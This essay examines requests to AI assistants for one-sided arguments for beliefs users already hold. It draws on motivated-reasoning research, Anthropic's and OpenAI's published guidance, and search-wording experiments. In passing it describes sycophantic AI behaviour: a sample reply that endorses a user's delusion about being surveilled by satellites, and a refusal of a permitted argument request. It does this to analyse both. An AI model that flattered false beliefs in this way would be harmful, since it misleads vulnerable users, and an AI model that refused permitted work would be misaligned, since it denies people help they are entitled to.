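# When people ask an AI to argue for what they already believe

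## What does it mean to ask for arguments for one's own belief?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write arguments on request. In a one-sided argument request, a person asks for the case for one conclusion without the case against it. Many ordinary tasks call for this, such as writing a persuasive essay for a teacher, a closing speech for a jury, or a brief for a debate against an opponent. But a person can also ask for the case for something they already believe or fear, and read it themselves. This raises a psychological question about what people want from such arguments, and a design question about whether the assistant's reply should include anything the person left out of the request.

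Three prompts will serve as examples throughout:

- "List the reasons my headaches could be a brain tumour."
- "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked."
- "Explain why my sister was wrong to cut me off."

Suppose the first request comes from a man who has had headaches for two weeks and is sleeping badly over them. The second comes from a woman who has watched many hours of video about the Apollo programme and now thinks NASA staged it. The third comes from someone whose sister stopped answering the phone in the spring. Each will read the answer alone and may come away more convinced. These are self-directed requests, meaning that the main audience is the person making them.

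Other people can make almost the same requests for different purposes. A medical student revising for an exam asks for reasons a patient's headaches could be a brain tumour, because the exercise is to build the case for a diagnosis before testing it. A debater whose coach has given her the conspiracy side types the moon prompt word for word because she needs a brief. A man about to enter family mediation, where a neutral third party hears both relatives, types the sister prompt word for word because he has to submit a statement of his own side. These requests are other-directed, since the product is for someone else.

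In the other-directed versions, someone else supplies the missing half of the case, so one-sidedness does little harm. The student's tutor will ask what evidence there is against a tumour, the opposing team will defend the moon landing, and the mediator will hear the sister. The man with the headaches has no tutor, so he gets only the list unless he looks for the other half himself.

The two uses overlap more than the examples suggest. The man in mediation is writing for the mediator, but he also reads his own statement, and he has probably believed most of it for months. The definition therefore goes by the main audience, though some requests will have two main audiences.

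### Why a belief needs arguments

The best-known explanation of why people want arguments for what they already believe comes from research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both, but most later writers keep the term for cases in which the directional goal prevails, which is the sense used here.

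Accuracy goals tend to make people more careful. In one of the experiments that Kunda reviews, people judged a defendant's guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. Telling people they would have to justify a judgment made no difference if they were told only after they had gone through the material. If the same holds for someone reading a chatbot's list of tumour symptoms, deciding afterwards to be sensible about it may be too late. Being careful also doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to defend their predictions thought harder but were swayed more by irrelevant details.

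Directional goals work differently, and this part of Kunda's account bears most on requests for arguments. Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion only if they can find enough to support it. Their wish affects how they search. They look through their memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion, and stop once they find some, without noticing how partial the search was. On another day, they might have been able to justify the opposite conclusion. People thus maintain what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

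Experiments on self-image show both the bias and its limits. Kunda and two co-workers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Those who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted memories, and recalled them sooner. In a related study of people chosen for being clearly extraverted or clearly introverted, both groups shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had heard praised. Yet the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, because what they already knew about themselves limited the shift.

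The third prompt fits this pattern. Someone who wants the quarrel to be the sister's fault will remember the birthday she forgot before they remember the loan they never repaid. But they may run out of reasons to blame her, perhaps because she behaved rather well or because the events are too muddled to show who was at fault. On Kunda's account, they would then have to accept, reluctantly, that she had a point. An assistant changes this because it can supply fluent reasons when the person has none left. The same is true of the moon prompt, and probably more so, since few people can produce from memory a technical-sounding argument about shadows in lunar photographs.

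The idea that people seek outside arguments because they need a respectable justification is a natural extension of Kunda's theory, but the experiments in the review do not test it. The review is mostly about what people do inside their own heads. Kunda deliberately left out studies of which people or information someone chooses to look at, unless those choices revealed biased reasoning. Asking a chatbot for arguments is a choice about what information to look at.

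Some evidence also suggests that people do not always feel the need to look objective. According to *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, a study of how people judge the beliefs of others, people ask for less evidence when a belief is morally beneficial, and sometimes treat its moral value as a reason in itself to hold it. For instance, a person might think that a brother ought to believe the best of his sister whatever the facts suggest. Evidence adds little to what already persuades someone who reasons this way.

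### A lower bar for welcome conclusions

People have to stop searching for reasons at some point, and when they stop depends on whether they like what they have found so far. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The psychologist Dan Gilbert described two of their experiments in a *New York Times* column, which Decision Science News quotes at length in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In the first, people who believed they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency put saliva on a strip and watched to see whether it would turn green. The experimenters told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those for whom the blank strip was bad news waited a lot longer before they accepted it.

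In the second experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from information on cards. They turned the cards over one at a time and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. The information was unflattering, and people who liked the student kept turning over cards, apparently hoping for something better, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich distinguishes two questions people ask about a claim. If they would like it to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?", and they can find some support for almost anything. If the claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually find a reason not to, since hardly any evidence is beyond criticism. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), say they mean this literally. In earlier work, they had asked people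 which standard of evidence was the proper one for settling a factual claim. Those who wanted to accept the claim picked a version of the first question, while those who wanted to reject it picked a version of the second.

Dawson and colleagues based their own experiment on a well-known logic puzzle. People see four cards and a rule of the form "if p, then q", and must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is the p card and the not-q card, because only those could break the rule, but in a typical study only about one person in five gets it right. Dawson and colleagues gave 44 students a questionnaire and used it to tell them whether their emotional reactions were strong or weak. The students then had to test the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with one of these temperaments had died early. For some students the claim was about their own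 temperament, and for others it was about the opposite one.

Among students who had reason to fear the claim because of their own temperament, 46% (11 of 24) chose the right two cards, compared with 10% (2 of 20) of those who had nothing to fear from it. So the wish to escape a conclusion can make people reason better, at least about how to test it. Earlier studies had found that offering money for the right answer mostly failed to do this. The sample is small, but the direction of the difference fits what others have seen with real political arguments. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had people read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. The readers argued against the side they disagreed with and didn't challenge the arguments that supported their own.

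The woman with the moon prompt has asked for the sort of argument she is least likely to examine. If the assistant had sent her the case against a hoax, she might have spent an hour looking for flaws in it.

These findings don't settle whether people's wishes shape their reasoning. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s explained most of the findings more simply, by arguing that people reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more likely. The saliva experiment can be explained this way, since somebody who feels perfectly well has good grounds to expect a clean result and to double-check a surprising one. The card experiment is harder to explain this way, because chance decided which temperament each student had to test. Still, the students may have doubted a claim that people like themselves were doomed, and people do test a rule better when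 they suspect it is false. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to tell motivated reasoning from other processes among the field's open questions. The woman with the moon prompt may not want the landing to be a hoax, and after that many hours of video may simply find a hoax the most likely explanation.

### Believing, wanting, and wanting confirmation

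Discussions of this subject often conflate holding a belief, wanting it to be true, and wanting it confirmed. Francis Bacon distinguished the first two in a passage from 1620 that Hutmacher and colleagues quote. He wrote that once the mind has settled on an opinion, either because it is an accepted belief or because it pleases, the mind draws everything else into agreement with it. Holding a belief may therefore be enough to produce this effect, even in someone who doesn't want the belief to be true. In a review, Hutmacher (2025) reports that people prefer information that fits their beliefs and rate it more favourably.

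The headache prompt shows best why the distinction matters. The man suspects a tumour and badly wants to be wrong. If he were a simple case of motivated reasoning, he would be asking "Must I believe this?" and looking for reasons why it is only tension or eyestrain. Instead, he has asked for reasons to believe it is a tumour. He may want to know how bad things look, which is an accuracy goal, and be pursuing it by asking for evidence that fits his fear. Psychologists call this habit a positive test strategy, and people can have it without wanting the belief to be true. He may be desperate for an answer of any kind. Kunda mentions in a footnote a proposed "need for structure", which is a need to reach some conclusion, whichever it is. Or a doctor may have dismissed his worry last week, and he wants someone to confirm that it was reasonable, even though he does not want it to be true.

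In the sister example, what a person wants to be true can also differ from what they believe. A person may want very much for her to be in the wrong without quite believing it, and may ask for arguments because of that doubt. Someone else may be certain that she was wrong and wish she hadn't been, because a good reason on her side would make it easier to call her.

Wanting a conclusion doesn't always lead people to look for support for it. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of consumer choices, with cheap and expensive products, and found no tendency for people to seek information that favoured their preferred option before they chose. Earlier research had established that people do look for support once they have decided. Shopping is very different from a family rupture, but the timing of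 the decision may matter there too. Someone still wondering whether the sister was wrong could send the same sentence as someone who decided months ago, but for a different reason.

A person can also have both accuracy and directional goals. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two as separate, so someone can care a lot about being right and also a lot about reaching one particular answer, though they note that other researchers treat more of one as less of the other. If the goals are separate, it is a mistake to sort users into those who want the truth and those who want comfort, because many will want both from the same reply.

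That makes it difficult to say what an assistant owes them. If the user is not after the truth, correcting them seems out of place. The debater does not want a paragraph on why the moon landing was real, and the reply she gets is arguably not a lie, since she and the assistant both know that it need not express the assistant's own view (Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this a performative assertion). Adding the other side unasked could even be a kind of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry for the good of their own beliefs. But if the user is going to believe the result, its truth matters, as it would in any other advice. On Kunda's account, the motivated user fits both descriptions. She wants one particular answer, and she needs to see it as what the evidence shows, so a list that she recognised as a debating exercise would be of little use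 to her.

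## Is such a request performative?

A short passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. The document, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes at length how Claude should behave. In the June 2026 wording, a sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true, while a performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own view. Only sincere assertions have to meet Claude's honesty norms. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, a brainstorm or a set of counterarguments, Claude is not lying when it writes things that don't reflect its considered view, though it may add a caveat saying so. The exemption also covers requests to play a role or to lie to the user.

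Anthropic does not want Claude to tell even the white lies most people tell about presents they dislike. Without some exemption for performative statements, Claude would be of little use to a debater.

However, Anthropic also says Claude must not create false impressions by means that include selective emphasis, technically true statements and misleading implicature (what a remark suggests without stating it). This is in tension with the exemption, because a one-sided argument consists of selective emphasis. A list of reasons why headaches could be caused by a tumour may contain nothing false and still leave the reader with a false impression.

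The two passages are consistent because Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay understands what is happening. Anthropic also does not object to emphasis in itself. In one of its examples, a pet has died of an illness that could have been caught in time, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic suggests that Claude point out how much clearer things look in hindsight, rather than claim that nothing could have been done.

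On this account, a one-sided reply is honest if the reader knows it is one-sided and has agreed to that. The debater meets both conditions. The woman who thinks NASA staged the landing typed the same words, but it is less clear that she does.

### An older word with another meaning

Philosophers know the word "performative" from J. L. Austin, who used it in the 1950s in a different sense, for utterances that do something instead of describing it. A person who says "I bet you sixpence" has made a bet, and a couple who say "I do" at the right moment become husband and wife. The speaker has to be in earnest, so two actors who say "I do" on stage do not become married. Austin called such speech a parasitic use of language and set it aside. Anthropic's performative assertions belong with the actors' lines, so Austin's theory of performatives does not help much with them, although another of his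 ideas will be useful below.

John Searle's 1975 account of fiction is closer. An ordinary assertion commits the speaker to the truth of what they say, to having some evidence for it, and to believing it. Searle argued that a novelist only pretends to make assertions, and deceives nobody because readers understand the convention that suspends those commitments. But he also noticed that novels contain some genuine assertions. Tolstoy opens *Anna Karenina* with a remark about happy and unhappy families, which he means as a claim about real families. And if Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, a reader who knows London can fairly say that Conan Doyle got it wrong.

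Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground clarifies the phrase "both speakers know". The common ground of a conversation is what the participants accept for the purposes of that conversation, with each assuming that the others accept it too. People can accept something without believing it, as friends do when they agree for a game that the butler did it. Stalnaker treats an assertion as a proposal to add its content to the common ground. For a reply to be performative in Anthropic's sense, the common ground must already include that the reply is an exercise. If the assistant treats the reply as an exercise but the user reads it as advice, it is not performative.

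### Whether the reader knows it is not a verdict

Most of the tasks that Anthropic gives as examples name a kind of writing, such as a persuasive essay, and anyone who asks for one knows roughly how to read it. The three prompts name no kind of writing. People say "explain why" when they want the true explanation, as when they ask why the boiler keeps cutting out, and the reply to "Explain why my sister was wrong to cut me off" can look just like the reply about the boiler. A chatbot also gives one-sided arguments and advice in the same window and usually in the same tone, so the user may not be able to tell which they are reading.

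A person can also know something without keeping it in mind. If a friend interrupted the woman with the moon prompt to ask whether ChatGPT really thought this about Apollo, she would probably say no, she had asked it for one side. Yet that evening she may tell her husband that even ChatGPT thinks the shadows look wrong. If she saves the list and rereads it in a month, she may no longer have the request that explains its slant in front of her. What she comes to believe from the list can outlast the conversation in which her request was common ground.

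Under Anthropic's condition, a reply is performative only if both parties know it doesn't directly express the assistant's own views, so the assistant would have to know that the user knows this. But it may have only a single line of text to go on, and the debater and the woman who believes in the hoax send the same line. An assistant that treats its reply as performative is therefore guessing that the user knows.

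Anthropic gives a related example that might seem to avoid the difficulty. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can answer without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes it clear that Claude is answering within the framework of tarot, and the user can still ask directly what Claude thinks of it. One could read the moon prompt the same way, as a question asked from within the hoax theory.

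That reading would be natural if she had asked what people who believe in the hoax usually point to, since the reply would then be a true report about them. But she asked for evidence that the landing was faked, and "evidence" is the ordinary word for what supports a claim about the real world. It isn't a term from the hoax theory in the way that the Tower is a term from tarot. Anthropic also advises more care where a framework could hurt someone, and mentions alternative medicine, which is closer to the case of the man with the headaches. It attributes that caution more to avoiding harm than to honesty.

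### Conclusions, premises and weight

Even when the debater knows that the assistant is arguing for a conclusion only for argument's sake, she needs the dates, statistics, studies and quotations in the argument to be right. If the assistant invents a NASA engineer who confessed to the hoax, the opposing team will look him up and she will lose the round. She agreed to receive a conclusion that the assistant might not hold, but not to receive invented evidence. Searle's point about Tolstoy and Paddington, that a performance can contain sincere assertions, also applies to her brief, where such assertions make up most of the text.

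This limits how much the exemption can excuse, even in the clearest case. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to require that the premises be true but not the conclusion, though this isn't enough for the moon prompt because a list of accurate facts could still mislead readers about how strongly they support the conclusion. The astronauts' photographs do show a black sky without stars, and NASA no longer has the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast and seems to have recorded over them. Neither fact is good evidence of a hoax, since a camera set for sunlit ground will not pick up faint stars, and copies of the broadcast survive.

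This is worse because she asked for the strongest evidence. An AI that puts the missing stars at the top of the list is sincerely claiming that they are the best evidence for a hoax. The claim may even be accurate, since the best evidence for a false theory can be very poor. But people don't usually take "the strongest evidence" to mean weak evidence that is merely better than the rest.

The headache prompt is different because the reply to it need not be performative. "Your headaches could be a brain tumour" is true of almost any headaches. The reply could add, also truly, that tumour headaches can be worse in the morning and can come with vomiting or blurred vision. The assistant can believe all of these claims and assert them sincerely. Such a reply doesn't need the performative exemption, so the exemption can't be used to defend it.

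The list could mislead the man because it omits that most headaches have other causes and that a migraine can also cause vomiting and disturbed vision. His case therefore falls under Anthropic's warning about selective emphasis and misleading implicature. The medical student gets the same true statements, but she has learned how rare such tumours are, or soon will.

In the quarrel with the sister, most of the premises come from the user, and the assistant cannot check whether she forgot a birthday or whether anyone owes her money. The assistant adds judgements, for instance that it is unfair to cut someone off without warning, or that adult siblings owe each other an explanation. The man preparing for mediation will present these sentences as his own, and the mediator will read them as his. He is the one asserting them, probably sincerely, and the assistant is only his ghostwriter. When the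 requester is the only reader, no one presents the statement to others as their own. The judgement that the sister is unfair then sounds like that of an outsider who has considered the matter, although the assistant has heard only one side.

### Believing what one knows to be a performance

A reader who remembers throughout that the reply is an exercise may still end up believing its conclusion, and this can happen when every premise in it is true. Austin separated a hearer's uptake, which means grasping what sort of act the speaker is performing, from further effects such as being frightened or persuaded. A juror can understand that a barrister argues for whoever pays the fee and still vote to acquit because of the closing speech, which is partly why people hire barristers.

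An argument can persuade people who don't trust the person making it. If a stranger says a bridge is unsafe and points to a crack in it, a listener can look at the crack instead of relying on the stranger's word. A note saying "this isn't my own view" means the assistant isn't vouching for the conclusion, but the woman with the moon prompt will still judge the arguments for herself. She will probably judge them kindly, because people set a low bar for conclusions they favour. People also tend to make too little allowance for how someone selected the evidence they see.

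The table applies the three points to each prompt and to its other-directed version.

| Who asks | Do they know it is not a verdict? | What does the reply offer as true? | Could they believe it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with headaches | Doubtful, since it reads like medical information | Every item on the list | Yes, and he is already afraid |
| Medical student | Yes, it is an exercise | Every item on the list | Briefly, until her tutor asks for the other half |
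| Woman who suspects a moon hoax | Perhaps while she is reading it | Photographs, dates, quotations, and their ranking as "strongest" | Yes, more firmly than before |
| Debater | Yes, she needs a brief | The same | Possibly, but the other team will answer it |
| Person cut off by a sister | Doubtful, since it sounds like an outsider's judgement | The judgement; the events are the requester's own | Yes |
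| Man in mediation | Yes, the statement is his own | The events, which he vouches for himself | He believes most of it already |

The entries about what is offered as true are nearly the same for each pair, so the debater is as entitled to accurate premises as the woman who believes in the hoax. The pairs differ mainly in what the requester knows about the reply and whether someone else will answer it.

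### What OpenAI's examples have in common and what separates them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its own rules for these cases in the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), its public account of how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* relies heavily on short sample exchanges with good and bad replies. OpenAI presents them as a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it. The examples below are from the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it revised the document in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could well affect the moon prompt.

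OpenAI wants its model to give balanced answers by default, but also to fulfil most requests for a view from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A user who wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys should get one, about human scale and street life. Refusing because such limits could hold back growth counts as a violation. A user who asks for the case that Stalin was a good leader should get that too, with an opening reminder that his regime caused millions of deaths. When a user says that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind, the model should try.

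One request has the form of a one-sided argument request but gets a very different answer. A user writes that television newscasters are speaking directly to them and reading their thoughts, says this is becoming stressful, and asks for help to "highlight the reasons they may be targeting me". In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant expresses sympathy and says it cannot tell the user why newscasters would single them out. It adds that such experiences can be a symptom of stress and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. The worst of the sample replies does as the user asked and suggests that hidden microphones, cameras and satellites are involved.

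The user's distress is the most obvious difference, but OpenAI rules out endorsing the belief with or without it. In a companion example, a calm user remarks that the newscasters can read their thoughts. The model is not supposed to agree, and should gently ask whether there were times when the broadcast didn't match what the user was thinking. OpenAI marks the same reply as having minor issues when the user is distressed, because it misses the distress. Distress therefore changes how the assistant should respond and whether it should mention a clinician.

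The examples don't divide neatly by audience. The user with the three-storey request never says who the argument is for. The user who wants to change their own mind about taxes is the audience, and OpenAI still wants the model to write the argument. But that request differs from the three prompts because it goes against what the user believes. The user already knows the case against taxes and can weigh the reply against it.

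A better explanation is that there are real reasons to limit the height of buildings, whether or not one finds them convincing, but no real reasons why newscasters would be targeting this viewer. Any list of such reasons has to be invented, as the one with the satellites was. The request therefore fails because the premises would be false, and even an openly performative reply to a debater needs accurate premises. The belief also concerns the user's own safety, so a user who accepted the list might act on it or be unable to sleep. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off, though they can change the default towards balance just by asking.

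The building and the newscasters differ in all these respects, so they are a poor guide to requests that fall in between, such as the moon prompt. It is about a matter of fact, and the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, but the user is calm and there are real photographs and missing tapes to put on the list. OpenAI's examples about a flat Earth come close. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should reply that the scientific consensus is otherwise and that it isn't there to persuade them. But that user hasn't asked for the case for a flat Earth. In another example, the model tells a frustrated user who doesn't want to hear about both sides that it will put things from their perspective from then on.

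Under the heading of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, OpenAI adds that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it. This could mean only that the model must not state anything as fact in one answer that it would deny in another. A one-sided list of true statements about Apollo would meet that standard, but so would much of what people usually mean by telling someone what they want to hear. A stricter reading is that the user should come away with the same picture of the facts however they ask. The list would fail that standard, because someone who asked "Was the moon landing faked?" would have got a very different picture. The stricter reading would also make it hard to write any debate brief on a factual matter.

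OpenAI's rule against lying also forbids the model from deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A user can lift this rule, but only explicitly. "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked" is explicit permission to leave out the other side, but it is harder to read as permission to hide how weak the evidence is.

One of OpenAI's comments amounts to an alternative to Anthropic's test. OpenAI allows an assistant to make up government statistics for a user writing satire because that user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". This test depends on what a user could fairly expect, so the assistant doesn't have to work out what this particular user has in mind. It can also be applied separately to each part of a reply. The satirist doesn't expect the figures to be true. The debater does, but doesn't expect the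 same of the conclusion. The man with the headaches reasonably expects everything he reads to be true. The test seems to fit these cases better than a single label for the whole reply, though it doesn't settle what he may expect about what the list leaves out.

### Agreeing to the format

The woman with the moon prompt might reply that she chose the format freely, and the points above don't fully answer her. A person who asks for one side knows there is another and can get it by typing one more sentence. Adults read manifestos, advertisements and opinion columns every day without needing a warning that the writer has an aim. An assistant that assumes she can't tell advocacy from a considered judgment is being condescending, and it might well condescend to the debater too. Anthropic's definition of deception, which depends on consent, supports her, as does the remark that the tarot user can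 always ask what Claude really thinks.

This is a good defence against the charge of lying. If she asks for one side and the assistant gives her accurate premises, it has not told her that the landing was faked.

A person who agrees to a format can still be affected by its content. People who buy a ticket to a horror film know that the monster is an actor, yet some of them still check behind the shower curtain when they get home. Their consent means that the cinema did not wrong them, but it doesn't keep them from being afraid afterward.

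Her consent is also more limited than it appears, because she knows that the list leaves things out but not how much. Five reasons to limit the height of buildings and five reasons to doubt the moon landing can be equally long and equally well written. Someone who sees only those lists can't tell that the first question is disputed and the second is settled. She could find out by asking for the other side, but on Kunda's account she may stop looking once she has a good list.

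The second half of Anthropic's definition concerns whether the person would consent if they understood what was happening. If someone told the man with the headaches that the list would leave out how unlikely a tumour is, and that he might be more frightened after reading it, he would probably ask for a different list. The woman might well consent, since she thinks the other side is propaganda. If hypothetical consent matters, answering the same kind of request could deceive one person and not another.

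A defender can reply that deception, in Anthropic's definition, means trying to create a false belief, and an assistant that writes what a user requested isn't trying to make anyone believe anything. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open how to treat a false belief that the assistant didn't aim to create but its designers could easily foresee. If every foreseeable misunderstanding were a deception, nobody could honestly write a manifesto, so foresight alone can't make a reply dishonest, though it may still be a reason not to send the reply in that form.

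Anthropic allows for such reasons. It limits its honesty principles to Claude's own assertions, and leaves the question of whether Claude should help with a task to its harm-avoidance principles and broader values. Showing that a reply is performative therefore clears the assistant of lying, but the reply may still be bad for the person who asked for it. Calling the headache list performative doesn't even clear the assistant of lying, because every line is a sincere claim about headaches and the man who asked for it will read it as one.

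## What does the wording of a query show about the motive behind it?

The wording of a query doesn't establish the motive behind it, even when a request such as "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked" sounds like it comes from someone who wants agreement. A directionally narrow query is one worded towards one answer, such as "caffeine health risks", and readers can recognize it from the wording alone. Confirmation-seeking means asking in order to have a belief supported, which people can do even with a neutrally worded question.

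*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) measured both the wording of queries and the motive behind them. It reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly on Google searches and partly on AI chatbots.

### Beliefs and search terms

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, future crime rates and the impact of nuclear energy. They also wrote the term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term on a seven-point scale, and any term off the midpoint counted as narrow. Most terms were balanced. The share of narrow terms ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus, and was 25% for caffeine.

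On every topic, the terms leaned towards what people already believed. The correlations were small, between 0.13 and 0.24, so belief accounted for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in the terms' direction. In a second study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation rose to 0.34. The lean may be stronger when people pick the subject themselves.

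Leung and Urminsky then asked these people why they had chosen their search terms, and only 8% said they wanted to confirm a belief. Excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31. In three later studies, 11%, 5% and 7.1% of people gave that answer to the same question.

In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Urminsky gives an example of why someone might run a search. The person might have argued with a friend about caffeine last week and want facts to win the next round. One-sided results would be what that person wanted, and blaming the search engine for failing to change their mind would be a mistake. Their search is other-directed, but it looks the same as a search by someone worried about their own coffee drinking.

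People can type the same query for different reasons. Between election day in 2020 and the inauguration, the higher a US state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" (a correlation of 0.53 across the states). Some of those people were probably hoping for good news. Others presumably thought Trump had won and wanted the details, and a Democrat could have typed the same words out of dread.

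### What the slanted results did

To test whether wording affects what people end up believing, Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". They assigned the terms at random, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards, on all six topics, each group leaned toward the view in its search term. The gap was smallest for crime rates, at 0.29 standard deviations, and largest for nuclear energy, at 1.39. The difference came from the search results rather than the words themselves. When the researchers gave 251 people different caffeine terms but showed them all the same balanced page of results, the groups' beliefs did not differ.

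Chatbot answers had a similar effect. Another 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of two opposite queries on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. The gap between the two groups was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, and it was also significant for caffeine, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Urminsky concludes in the podcast that a small caveat at the end is not enough. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the caveat didn't close the gap. It may still have reduced the gap, but the experiment didn't test this because nobody read the same reply without the caveat.

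A narrow search could even affect which drink people chose. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

In ordinary life, though, people choose their own search terms, so one study had 751 people write their own caffeine queries. Half of them searched with those queries, and the rest all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones in both groups, with a coefficient of 0.64 for people who used their own terms and 0.55 for the others. The wording of the query accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. A narrow query does help a belief persist after a search, but most of these beliefs would have persisted anyway.

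Leung and Urminsky tried several ways of weakening the effect. Getting people to search a second time did not help. Asking them before they searched to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. They say such prompts have "limited efficacy", which is fair, though nearly halving the gap with one question is not negligible.

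Changing the results required no effort from users. In the last study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some used a version instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and others used one instructed to cover pros and cons and several perspectives in an answer of the same length. Those who read the broad answers took a more favourable view of ageing minds, averaging 3.98 on the belief scale against 3.40. They rated the answers no less useful or relevant. In a small separate survey, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

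The difference between 3.98 and 3.40 shows that beliefs changed, which is what Leung and Urminsky set out to test, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate. Broader results help only if the added material is good. Leung and Urminsky give the example of searches about where Barack Obama was born, where broader results would dilute the misinformation some people see and introduce it to others. The moon landing is a similar topic. The participants had also set out to learn about a subject, and none had told the chatbot to argue one side. A debater who asked for a brief and received pros and cons might well rate the answer as less useful.

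### How a curious person comes to ask a slanted question

One habit that may explain the headache prompt is the positive test strategy, which means looking for cases that fit an idea. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who named the strategy in 1987, argued that it is often a good way to discover that the idea is wrong.

Suppose a woman suspects that she gets migraines when she eats cheese, and only then. Over 100 days, she eats cheese on ten and has a migraine on ten, and six of those days coincide. Four of the ten cheese days contradict her because she had no migraine, while only four of the other 90 do, because she had a migraine without eating cheese. When the suspected cause and the effect are both uncommon, as they are here, she would find mistakes much faster with the positive test, which means checking the days she ate cheese.

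But her diary can show that she is wrong, whereas a request for "reasons cheese causes migraines" brings back only reasons. The man with the headaches may have the same problem. If he had asked what tumour headaches are usually like, the reply might have described symptoms he doesn't have, and he could have worried a little less. Instead he asked for reasons why his headaches could be a tumour, which left very little room for evidence against the idea, and he may not realise that the two questions are different.

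Mark Snyder and William Swann showed in 1978 how readily this happens in conversation. They gave students a description of an extravert or an introvert and asked them to choose twelve interview questions from a list to find out whether a stranger fitted it. Students checking for an extravert favoured questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a party, while those checking for an introvert favoured questions about what made it hard to open up to people. In the interviews, the strangers' answers made them sound like the type the interviewer was checking for, since even a shy person can say how to liven up a party.

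The researchers had picked the hypothesis, and the students had no stake in whether a stranger was outgoing. The students still asked questions that were almost certain to support the hypothesis. "Explain why my sister was wrong to cut me off" has the same structure as the party question, because any straightforward answer will include reasons why she was wrong.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often people do this, since Snyder and Swann supplied the list of questions and many of them were loaded. Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok later found that people prefer questions whose answers would separate the two types when such questions are available. That fits the search studies, in which most terms were balanced. Urminsky says in the podcast that for some topics most people may search in a balanced way, but those who don't tend to lean towards what they already think.

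### How many narrow queries come from people seeking confirmation?

Suppose that 100 people each send one query, that 25 of the queries are narrow, as with caffeine, and that 8 of the people are seeking confirmation, as in the study of foods. Even if all eight write narrow queries, they account for only 8 of the 25, or 32%. The other 17 come from people with some other reason, so an assistant that treated every narrow query as a bid for agreement would be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

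The true share is probably lower, because not all confirmation-seekers write narrow queries. If they were only twice as likely as other people to write them, they would account for about 15% of narrow queries.

However, the calculation depends on the 8%, which is self-reported. The table shows the result if the true figure is three times as high.

| How often confirmation-seekers write narrow queries | If 8 in 100 people seek confirmation | If 24 in 100 do |
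|---|---|---|
| Always | 32% of narrow queries are theirs | 96% |
| Twice as often as others | 15% | 39% |
| As often as others | 8% | 24% |

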